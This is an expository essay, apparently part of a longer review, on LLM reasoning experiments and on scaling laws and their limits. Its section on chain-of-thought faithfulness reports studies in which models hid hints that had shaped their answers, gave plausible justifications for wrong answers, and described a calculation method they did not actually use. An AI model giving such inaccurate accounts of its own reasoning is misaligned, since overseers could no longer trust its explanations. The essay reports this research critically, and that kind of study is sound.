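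Majumdar also argues that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status. This depends on how one measures the change. If scores run from 0 to 1, replacing 1% of the tasks can lower the average score by at most 0.01, so a system that passed by more than that would still pass. Changing every task slightly, for instance by rewording it, is riskier because performance might then fall sharply on all of them at once.

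## Controlled experiments on model reasoning

The mathematical limits concern what a transformer could compute with the best possible weights. To find out what trained models do, researchers usually take a problem that a model can solve, change one feature, and measure how far accuracy falls. If the same method still solves the changed problem, a large drop suggests that the model relied on recall. In other experiments, researchers examine the model's chain of thought or the activity inside the network to find out how it reaches its answers.

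### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of 11 tasks. One was addition in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and a column carries when it reaches nine. To add 45 and 38, a student first adds 5 and 8 to get thirteen, which is one nine with four left over, then writes 4 and carries 1. The answer is 84 instead of the 83 it would be in base 10, but the procedure of adding columns and carrying is the same.

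They tested early-2023 versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude and Google's PaLM-2. GPT-4 was generally the strongest, and these are some of its scores when the prompt told it to think step by step:

| Task | Changed rule | Usual rules | Changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Working out what a Python program returns | Lists count from 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
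| Deciding whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops start in each other's places | 87.8% | 53.6% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | Reversed rule for one attribute | 100% | 61.0% |

Guessing would score 50% on the chess task, so GPT-4 had almost no ability left there. To check that the model had understood the new rules, Wu and colleagues also asked easier questions, such as which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 got 90% of those right, so misunderstanding explains only a small part of the drop.

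Familiarity with a base seems to explain GPT-4's accuracy better than the base's closeness to 10. GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, even though those are closer to 10. But when the prompt included 16 worked examples, its accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%. A model that had only stored base-10 sums could not have improved this much. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model. They also found that models that did well under the usual rules generally did better under the changed ones.

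Part of the drop may come from the difficulty of the task, as Wu and colleagues concede that base 9 could be harder because its sums tend to have more digits. They did not test people but supposed that people could adapt to the new rules given enough time. That is plausible, although someone adding in base 9 for the first time would surely make mistakes. All four models came out before the first reasoning models, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

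### New numbers and irrelevant facts

A smaller change is to keep a problem's rules and replace its details. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, into templates with slots for names and numbers. The researchers, mostly at Apple, generated 50 versions of each question and tested 25 models on them. They also added one or two clauses that required extra working and, in a separate test, a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer.

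In an invented problem with an irrelevant clause, Nadia collects 30 shells on Monday and 45 on Tuesday. On Wednesday she collects twice as many as on Monday, but six of them are slightly chipped. How many shells does she have? The answer is 30 + 45 + 60 = 135, because the chipped shells still count. On a similar problem about fruit, OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the pieces that were smaller than average.

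| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

The results for new names and numbers are weaker evidence than the paper suggests. Chance could explain why a model's score varied from one set of 100 questions to the next, which Mirzadeh and colleagues found striking. Gemma2-9B's scores ranged over more than 12 points, with a standard deviation of 3.0, but random errors on one question in five would produce a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4 questions per set. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the centre of the spread on the new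 ones, which may mean that the original questions had leaked into training. Even these drops are uncertain, because Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that they are not statistically significant under the assumptions of another team, Ivanova and colleagues.

The irrelevant clause lowered scores by more than chance can explain. Every model in the table lost at least 15 points compared with the version that changed only names and numbers. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question without the clause generally did not restore its score. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign of pattern matching, in which the model turns phrases into operations because similar phrases went with those operations in training.

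Some items were less clear-cut than the shells question. One asked how much more some loaves cost than some muffins if the buyer planned to donate part of the purchase. The intended answer ignores the donation, but a reader could reasonably assume it was relevant. Other items were not ambiguous in this way. For example, when o1-preview was asked what a shopper should pay now, it calculated last year's lower prices instead.

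*GSM-Symbolic* claimed that the performance of a pupil who understood the maths would not vary as the models' did, but it included no human comparison group. Real pupils can be suggestible. In a study from around 1980, researchers in Grenoble, France, told young schoolchildren how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked for the captain's age. Most of the children combined the numbers and gave an age.

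In a different test, newer models were much better than older ones at ignoring irrelevant information. *DERELAB* (2026) studies defeasible reasoning, in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. It gives a model a series of updates and measures how often an irrelevant one makes the model wrongly change its answer. On the easy problems, the rate was 36.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and 15.2% for Llama 3.1 70B, but 0.9% for GPT-5.1 and 0.2% for Qwen3-32B.

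Irrelevant updates still somewhat affected GPT-5.1's confidence. On the easy problems, relevant updates moved it only 1.29 times as much as irrelevant ones. For Llama 3.1 8B the ratio was 0.68, so irrelevant updates moved its confidence more than relevant ones. *DERELAB* did not rerun the shell-type questions, but a rerun might also be hard to interpret now because Apple's work has been public since 2024 and developers could have trained their models on similar distractions.

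### Longer versions of the same problem

Researchers can also keep the rules the same and make a problem longer. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri and colleagues tested models on multiplication, logic-grid puzzles and a problem of choosing numbers from a list. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and two four-digit numbers only 4% of the time. Dziri's team also trained GPT-3 on a huge number of multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones.

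The researchers represented each calculation as a graph of small steps and looked for pieces of that graph in the training data. According to Mirzadeh and colleagues' summary, complete pieces of the calculation appeared much more often in training when the model's answer was correct than when it was wrong. This suggests that the models were combining fragments they had seen, and that this method failed as the problems grew. Few people can multiply four-digit numbers in their heads either, but someone who has learned long multiplication on paper can extend it to longer numbers without further teaching.

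The most disputed experiment of this kind is *The Illusion of Thinking*, which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in June 2025. They used four puzzles whose size they could increase, and compared reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with versions that did not write long chains of thought. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well or better. On medium-sized ones, the reasoning models did better, and on large ones both kinds scored close to zero. As the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, the reasoning models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had not run out of tokens. Even giving them the solution algorithm for one of the puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi, barely helped.

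In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a spare peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the other n − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Three disks take 7 moves, ten take 1,023, and fifteen take 32,767.

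In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which named Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author, Alex Lawsen objected that the models had run out of tokens. If each move takes about ten tokens to write, fifteen disks need roughly 330,000 tokens, and the Apple team allowed 64,000. Under that assumption, every answer for 13 disks or more was bound to fail, however well the model reasoned. Lawsen also reported that models could write a short program to print the moves for fifteen disks. This shows that they knew the algorithm, which is in many textbooks, but not that they could carry it out for thousands of steps without running a program.

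The output limit cannot explain the whole collapse, because the reasoning models were already failing at around ten disks, where the answer takes only about 10,000 tokens. They may sometimes have stopped because of the length of the list of moves, in which case the failure would have more to do with persisting through a long answer than with reasoning.

Lawsen's other objection, that some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible to solve, invalidated part of the study. In these puzzles, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat without breaking a safety rule about who may be left with whom. With a boat that holds three, no solution exists for six or more pairs, yet the Apple team included such puzzles and marked the models wrong. Lawsen later explained that he had written his reply partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but this objection was correct.

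In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, a Spanish team, reran both puzzles. They asked for the Hanoi moves a few at a time to keep each answer short, but the models still had trouble at around eight disks. On river crossings that had a solution, the models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. These puzzles may be easier than they sound, because the boat must have held at least four people, and a boat of that size can carry any number of pairs by repeating a simple routine. The reruns still show a weakness at long, exact sequences of moves, but they remove most of the evidence from river crossing.

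### The nine-puzzle study

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) extended the Apple design to nine puzzles, including Sudoku, Rubik's Cube and Boolean satisfiability (finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions). A program checked each answer, and a single illegal move counted as failure. The six models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Apple had also tested, and newer ones such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro.

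The newer models got further, with GPT-5 Pro solving about 80% of the problems it attempted and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%. Most models failed at satisfiability from the third level of difficulty, but GPT-5 Pro still solved it at the sixth. On the Tower of Hanoi, however, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 got past the fourth level. Average success across all the models dropped most steeply between the third and fourth levels.

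Utsho and colleagues expected a model that carries out an algorithm to get worse gradually as problems grow, and they took abrupt collapse as a sign of shallow pattern matching. Their own formula contradicts this, because errors compound in it as they do in LeCun's. A model that makes 99.9% of its moves correctly would solve a five-disk Tower of Hanoi 97% of the time, an eight-disk one 77%, a ten-disk one 36% and a twelve-disk one less than 2%. The number of moves roughly doubles with every disk, so a model that carries out the algorithm with rare random slips also collapses.

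Another problem with the study is that it kept the token limit the same as the puzzles became harder, and counted answers the model did not finish within that limit as "collapse". It also records only one result for each model, puzzle and level. The Sudoku results look especially odd because only two of the six models passed even the first level, which was supposed to be a basic check of rules and formatting. The puzzle and the answer were both strings of 81 characters, so trouble with the format may account for many of those failures. The experiment still gives useful evidence that strong models working without tools failed on long puzzles, but it does not show whether they lacked a method or made mistakes while following one.

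### What brittleness and human error can show

These experiments all find some brittleness, meaning that performance drops sharply after a change that should not matter much. If a model adds well in base 10 but badly in base 9, it does not reliably apply one general procedure for addition. It may still have such a procedure but often fall back on base-10 habits, as GPT-4's improvement after a few worked examples suggests. Brittleness matters a great deal to anyone using the model on unfamiliar work, but it is better evidence about how reliably a model reasons than about whether it ever does.

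Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, review many such findings and sort them by the type of reasoning and the type of failure. Many of the failures resemble well-known human errors. Models, like people, reason worse about unfamiliar subjects, give too much weight to the first figure they see, and give different answers to logically equivalent questions that are worded differently. In other cases models differ greatly from people. For example, earlier information interferes much more with a model's recall of later updates than with a person's.

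Testing people on the same items would therefore help show whether the errors reflect a gap between models and humans. If people made the same errors at the same rate, the errors could not show that LLMs lack human-level reasoning, whereas the gap would be specific to the models if people almost never made them. The comparison would still depend on conditions, since solving a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi with pencil, paper and an afternoon is very different from reciting 1,023 moves aloud.

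In *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, Marcus read the review by Song and colleagues as further evidence that LLMs are the wrong route to AGI and that spending nearly a trillion dollars had not fixed their reasoning. (He discloses that Noah Goodman, who co-wrote the review, once worked at his start-up.) His conclusion goes further than the review, which explicitly does not try to settle whether models reason as humans do. The review also cannot show how often models fail, because it catalogues failures and leaves out successes.

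The review calls some failures fundamental, by which it means they are usually intrinsic to the design of LLMs. But it attributes biased reasoning partly to human errors in the training text and feedback from biased human raters, and a developer could change both without changing the design. Its account of theory of mind also shows how quickly results become outdated. GPT-3 largely failed the standard tests, while GPT-4o and o1-mini pass many of them, although small changes to the wording can still cause errors.

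A model's failure soon becomes outdated as evidence about its architecture, because each experiment tests one set of weights, while a claim about the architecture covers every set of weights that training could produce. In *DERELAB*, Qwen3-32B made the error about one seventy-fifth as often as Llama 3.1 70B on the easy problems, although both are transformers and Qwen is less than half the size. The difference probably comes from training. A success remains useful as evidence for longer because it shows that the architecture can do the task, provided the answer was not in the training data. A failure that persisted through several generations of models from different companies would begin to be evidence against the architecture.

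### Whether the chain of thought gives the real reason

Researchers test whether a chain of thought is a direct record of a model's reasoning by planting a cue that influences the answer and checking whether the model mentions it.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions preceded by a few solved examples. In one condition, they reordered the choices in the examples so that the correct answer was always (A). The models then picked (A) more often on the real question, even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% across 13 tasks. The models almost never mentioned the pattern in their explanations, and instead gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer.

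Anthropic applied the same idea to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked each question with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the suggested answer with the hint, the hint had probably caused the change. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The chains that omitted the hint were on average longer than those that mentioned it, so the omission was not simply for brevity.

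People also misreport why they do things. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often explain their choices with a plausible theory because they have no access to the real cause. So an inaccurate explanation does not by itself show that no reasoning took place.

Chains of thought can also help a model reach its answer. On a long calculation, the written steps carry results that later steps depend on, as in the five-ball experiments described earlier. In the faithfulness tests, a hint gives the model the answer, so it does not need the written steps to get there. These tests show that a chain of thought can leave out something important, but they give little information about how often the written steps produce the answer when a problem requires them.

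### Evidence from inside the network

Because written explanations are unreliable, some researchers examine the network directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used circuit tracing to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a substitute network that imitates the original but breaks its activity into "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable idea. They then traced which features influenced which others as the network produced an answer.

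One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found that features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they suppressed those features and inserted the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This change is much stronger evidence of a two-step inference than a correct answer alone, which the model could have produced from a stored direct link between Dallas and Austin.

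When the model added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1. It had apparently learned to explain a different method from the one it used, which is consistent with the faithfulness tests.

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the substitute network does not match the original perfectly. The examples show that an LLM can make a multi-step inference internally, but not that it usually answers questions this way.

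Behavioural tests suggest that newer models can follow longer chains of facts without writing anything down. *Think Fast* (2026), which measures what models can do without a chain of thought, reports that the best ones reliably follow five or six linked facts. That is well beyond the Dallas example, but still short compared with what the same models can do when they write out their steps. The proofs about composition don't rule this out, because the bound that holds at realistic sizes covers only a single layer.

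In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis and colleagues studied where such abilities come from. They took two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had affected the answers to 80 questions. Half the questions were factual and half required simple mathematical reasoning, such as finding the slope of a line. The estimates used influence functions, which approximate how a model's output would change if a document had slightly more or less weight in training.

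The most influential documents often contained the answers to the factual questions, but rarely the answers to the reasoning questions. Each factual question depended on different documents, while the same documents tended to matter for many reasoning questions of the same type. These shared documents often described a method, for instance with a formula or code. The models seemed to have learned procedures from text and applied them to new numbers.

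The models recalled the method, not the answer. This fits the brittleness findings, since a procedure learned mostly from base-10 examples could easily fail in base 9. However, the study covers only simple problems and a small sample of the pretraining text, and it does not show that models can invent their own methods.

### Simulated reasoning as reasoning

Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* that imitation can be enough for reasoning, in reply to critics who would accept all this evidence and still call the result an imitation. Reasoning models learn to reproduce the way people think out loud, and then use their own text to test a line of thought, find errors and try again. If this process solves new problems, they argue, it is a form of reasoning, even if the model does not understand the concepts involved as a person does. They think Bender and colleagues'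 2021 comparison of language models to "stochastic parrots" suited earlier models but not these, because a parrot learns nothing from its own utterances.

The argument is persuasive for tasks where only the result matters, such as addition, because a simulated addition gives a real sum. But the argument assumes that the written steps contribute to the answer. If a hint has already determined a model's answer before the model writes a justification, the model is only imitating the appearance of reasoning.

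Kempt and Lavie distinguish "human-level" from "human-like" reasoning and do not claim that models reason as people do. They treat simulated reasoning as covering only part of what humans do. They discuss Felin and Holweg's objection that people approach the world with causal theories and can reject a claim as impossible, while LLMs rely only on statistical regularities. Kempt and Lavie answer that models that correct their own mistakes may be capable of more than this objection implies.

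They concede that the models' reasoning is brittle because they lack common sense and grounding in the world. That may explain some failures, but it does not explain the improvement in handling irrelevant information. Qwen3-32B had the lowest error rate that *DERELAB* reported, although it was trained on text alone and was no more grounded in the physical world than the Llama models.

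## Measurements of what scaling buys

A puzzle experiment tests one set of weights. Judging whether scaling leads to AGI also requires knowing how results change as developers build larger networks and train them for longer. For pretraining, researchers summarise this in scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, training data or compute. The loss is the average penalty of −log p per token described earlier, measured on text the model has not trained on.

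### How loss falls with size and data

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable weights) on up to 23 billion tokens. The loss fell along smooth curves called power laws. With plenty of data, doubling the size of the network multiplied the loss by about 0.95. When they divided the compute C optimally between size and data, the loss was proportional to C^(−0.05), so halving it would take about a million (2²⁰) times the compute. The network's shape hardly mattered. A 6-layer network came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer one of similar size.

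For ten times as much compute, Kaplan's team recommended making the network 5.5 times larger and using only 1.8 times as much text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) found that this gave large models too little data. Developers normally shrink the adjustments to the weights as training nears its end, but Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every length of run, which made short runs look worse than necessary. After training more than 400 models, Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing size and data equally, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute.

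DeepMind tested whether a smaller model trained on more data would perform better. Its Gopher model had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With the same compute, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, more than 7 points above Gopher.

Their formula for the loss is

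L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The other terms are the extra loss from having a finite network and from training it on a finite amount of text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla they give

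L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

With ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, the result is

L = 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81

Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so this is a hundredfold increase in compute for a 6% fall in loss.

The constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, then at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours in one of Hoffmann's charts and refitted the formula. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 had inflated the data term by about 13%. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, which give a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 1.89 for the scaled-up version.

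This correction left the advice to use about 20 tokens per parameter unchanged but altered the floor. The original formula predicts a loss of 1.81 for the larger model, while the corrected formula implies that no model could get below 1.82 on that text, give or take 0.03. The floor also depends on the text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to a different collection of web pages, and its fit implies a floor of about 1.87.

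Companies often ignore the 20-to-1 ratio on purpose. According to the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter. The corrected formula predicts a loss of about 2.02 for a model trained this way on Chinchilla's text. That is somewhat worse than Chinchilla's loss and takes about 20% more training compute, but the model is one-ninth the size, which makes it much cheaper to run. A company may therefore make its new flagship model no bigger than the last one to limit the cost of serving customers, rather than because scaling has failed.

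### What a small fall in loss can hide

A hundredfold increase in compute lowers the total loss by only 6%, but that total includes E, which no model can remove. The relevant measure is the avoidable part of the loss, which falls by about half, from 0.25 to 0.12, according to the published constants.

The average loss also doesn't show which predictions improved. Suppose one token in a hundred is hard, such as the step in a proof where the writer needs an idea. A model that raises its probability for that token from 1% to 50% has learned something important, but its average loss falls by only ln(50)/100, or about 0.04. Another model could get the same fall by raising its probability for each of the other 99 tokens by a factor of 1.04, perhaps because it predicts punctuation better.

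Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvements in loss may hide what look like qualitative changes in capability. They compared the loss to the growth of an economy, which does not show which particular technologies are behind it.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On some tasks, models across a wide range of sizes did no better than guessing, but above a certain size performance improved abruptly. Wei and colleagues concluded that extrapolating from smaller models could not predict such abilities, and they asked whether further scaling would produce more. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) credits them with listing 137 emergent abilities.

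Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps often come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it succeeds with probability p¹⁰:

| Accuracy per token | Whole answer correct |
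|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |

Under all-or-nothing scoring, a model whose accuracy per token improves steadily from 50% to 95% seems to acquire an ability suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities on BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under only two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing. When they gave partial credit, many of the jumps became gradual improvements.

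Their objection is a good one, and according to the survey, Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated it, but the practical problem remains. A person who needs a correct ten-digit number gets no benefit from nine correct digits, so the improvement is sudden for them even if the underlying change is gradual. The survey also mentions work by Steinhardt and colleagues that found emergence with continuous measures.

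Partial credit makes forecasting easier only if researchers know which ability to measure and can detect progress on it in small models. They can do both for long multiplication, but nobody has a per-token accuracy measure for the ability to run a research project.

### Did scaling hit a wall?

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg also reported disappointing results at Google and Anthropic. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI by then, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. At the NeurIPS conference that December, he said that pretraining as people knew it would end because there is only one internet to train on.

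OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and called it its largest model so far. GPT-4.5 was very expensive to use, and in OpenAI's own results it scored far below o3-mini, a much cheaper reasoning model, on competition mathematics. GPT-5 followed in August. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model gave better returns at the time.

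Both sides could cite this as evidence. Those who thought scaling was finished could point out that the biggest pretraining run had not produced the best model. Their opponents could point out that OpenAI had moved its money to another kind of scaling, so it was no longer testing what bigger networks could do.

In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) plotted scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, against training compute and treated a score of 90% as a stand-in for AGI. On his curve, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 12 percentage points at 10²⁵ operations, about 3 at 10²⁶, and less than 1 beyond 10²⁷. He concluded that scale alone was no longer the path to AGI.

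The curve cannot support that conclusion. Shukla chose an S-shaped function, which has to flatten, and anchored it to two models. Scores on any test with a maximum of 100% must flatten too as they approach it. He also used Hoffmann's α of 0.34 as the exponent for compute, but it is the exponent for the number of parameters. When model size and data grow together in the best proportion, the exponent for compute is αβ/(α + β), or about 0.15. Shukla does show that MMLU-Pro was running out of room to measure progress, which is a different problem.

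### OpenAI's measurements of its base models

Better evidence about pretraining appeared in November 2026, when Pachocki reported in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* how well the company's base models predict unseen text. The measure is log-perplexity, another name for the loss. The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains, so the numbers are not comparable with Chinchilla's.

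| Base model | Log-perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | Useful chains of thought |
| Models of 2026 | below 0.8 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A recent model | about 0.76 | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |

If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model assigns to the correct next token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76.

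The chart accompanying these figures partly supports the claim that scaling has hit a wall. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that GPT-4 differed little from the base model of GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress over that period seems to have come from work done after pretraining. The exception was GPT-4.5, which scored about as well as the later GPT-5.5. Although GPT-4.5 disappointed people in 2025, it had a lower loss, as the scaling laws predict for a larger network. The improvement was not yet worth the cost of running the model.

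From GPT-5.3 onwards, the loss began falling again, and quickly. The stall in pretraining ended within three years, so it was not a permanent limit on transformers. But this does not show that bigger networks caused the recovery. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, with a smaller contribution from AI systems, and does not say how much each contributed. If most of the gain came from new training methods, the 2024 argument that old-style pretraining was running out would still be defensible.

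The measurements also have weaknesses. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and a tokenizer that packs more text into each token makes each token harder to predict. If OpenAI did not correct for the change, the flat stretch may hide some progress. According to thezvi, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it has little held-out data. Microsoft has provided at least one outside comparison. It tested its MAI-2 base model on the same text with the same tokenizer and reported 0.819, close to the result for the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

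The link Pachocki draws between loss and ability is harder to assess. He writes that the model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking answers to open problems that OpenAI had been posing to its models for more than a year. But thezvi objects that OpenAI was improving many things at once, so the lower loss need not have caused the breakthroughs. Pachocki also concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a related objection from researchers at Google DeepMind, that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

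He also expects that, as models approach the unknown floor, the loss will fall more slowly but each small reduction will bring a larger increase in intelligence. The hard-token example shows why that could be true. But this expectation also makes his view hard to refute, because either a fast or a slow fall in loss would fit it.

### An index of what finished models can do

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures finished models instead of base networks. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one scale so that it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch puts the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year.

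The index gained 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5, while OpenAI's base models barely improved at predicting code. Anyone who judged AI progress in those years by pretraining alone would have missed most of it. The index gained another 17 points between GPT-5 and Astra in about thirteen months, which is also hard to reconcile with a general slowdown.

The index has no threshold for human level or AGI, and it can only cover abilities that someone has built a benchmark for. A system's score could rise steadily while the system still lacked, say, long-term memory. A rise of ten points has no fixed meaning outside the scale. The index is good evidence that progress continued after the reports that it had stalled, but little evidence of how far systems remain from human level.

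### Returns to reinforcement learning and longer answers

When OpenAI launched o1 in 2024, it published charts of the model's accuracy on AIME. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, both for reinforcement learning and for test-time compute, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of points. OpenAI did not include the amounts of compute on the charts.

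Taking the most common of 64 answers raised the AIME score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero by nearly 16 points, an average of between two and three points per doubling of test-time compute. Further attempts do not help when the model's most common answer is wrong.

Khatri and colleagues studied reinforcement learning much more systematically in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), using more than 400,000 hours of processor time. They fitted the success rate R on held-out problems with an S-shaped curve:

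R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate, C is the compute used, and C_mid is the amount of compute that achieves half of the possible gain. A is the ceiling the curve approaches, and B controls how steeply it rises. With invented values of R₀ = 20%, A = 60% and B = 1, using C_mid gives a success rate of 40%. Ten times as much compute gives about 56%, and a hundred times as much gives 59.6%.

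Khatri and colleagues used their curve to predict the result of a run of 100,000 processor-hours from its earlier stages. They also found that many popular adjustments to the algorithm change how quickly a model approaches the ceiling but hardly move the ceiling, although some recipes had higher ceilings than others. The curve therefore shows the limit for one model trained with one recipe, and another recipe could exceed it. Its flattening does suggest that more compute alone will not make up for a poor recipe, which fits the earlier evidence that reinforcement learning works mostly at the edge of what pretraining has made possible.

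Ord worries mainly about cost. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he estimated from OpenAI's charts that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more compute to achieve a gain that test-time compute achieves with 100 times more. Reinforcement learning began as such a small part of the training budget that a company could multiply it by a thousand without much trouble. Once it costs about as much as pretraining, every further tenfold increase multiplies the whole training bill. Test-time compute needs no new training, but customers pay for it with every answer.

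Falling prices have partly offset this. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of reaching a given score had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark, so a level of reasoning that is very expensive today may soon be cheap. But Ord's estimate concerns the cost of improving performance further, not of matching last year's. His figures also come from charts without units for a model that is now two years old, so they are better evidence that returns were logarithmic than of their exact size.

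### Data, power and money

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, with a wide margin of error. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated, by one of their methods, that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 292 trillion tokens and about 30,000 times Chinchilla's compute. Pretraining a model of roughly that size by their recipe would therefore use all the available text. Developers can loosen this limit by reusing text, adding images and video, or training on text that models have written. But the supply of text is still a practical constraint, which Sutskever described as having only one internet, and it applies regardless of what a transformer could do in principle.

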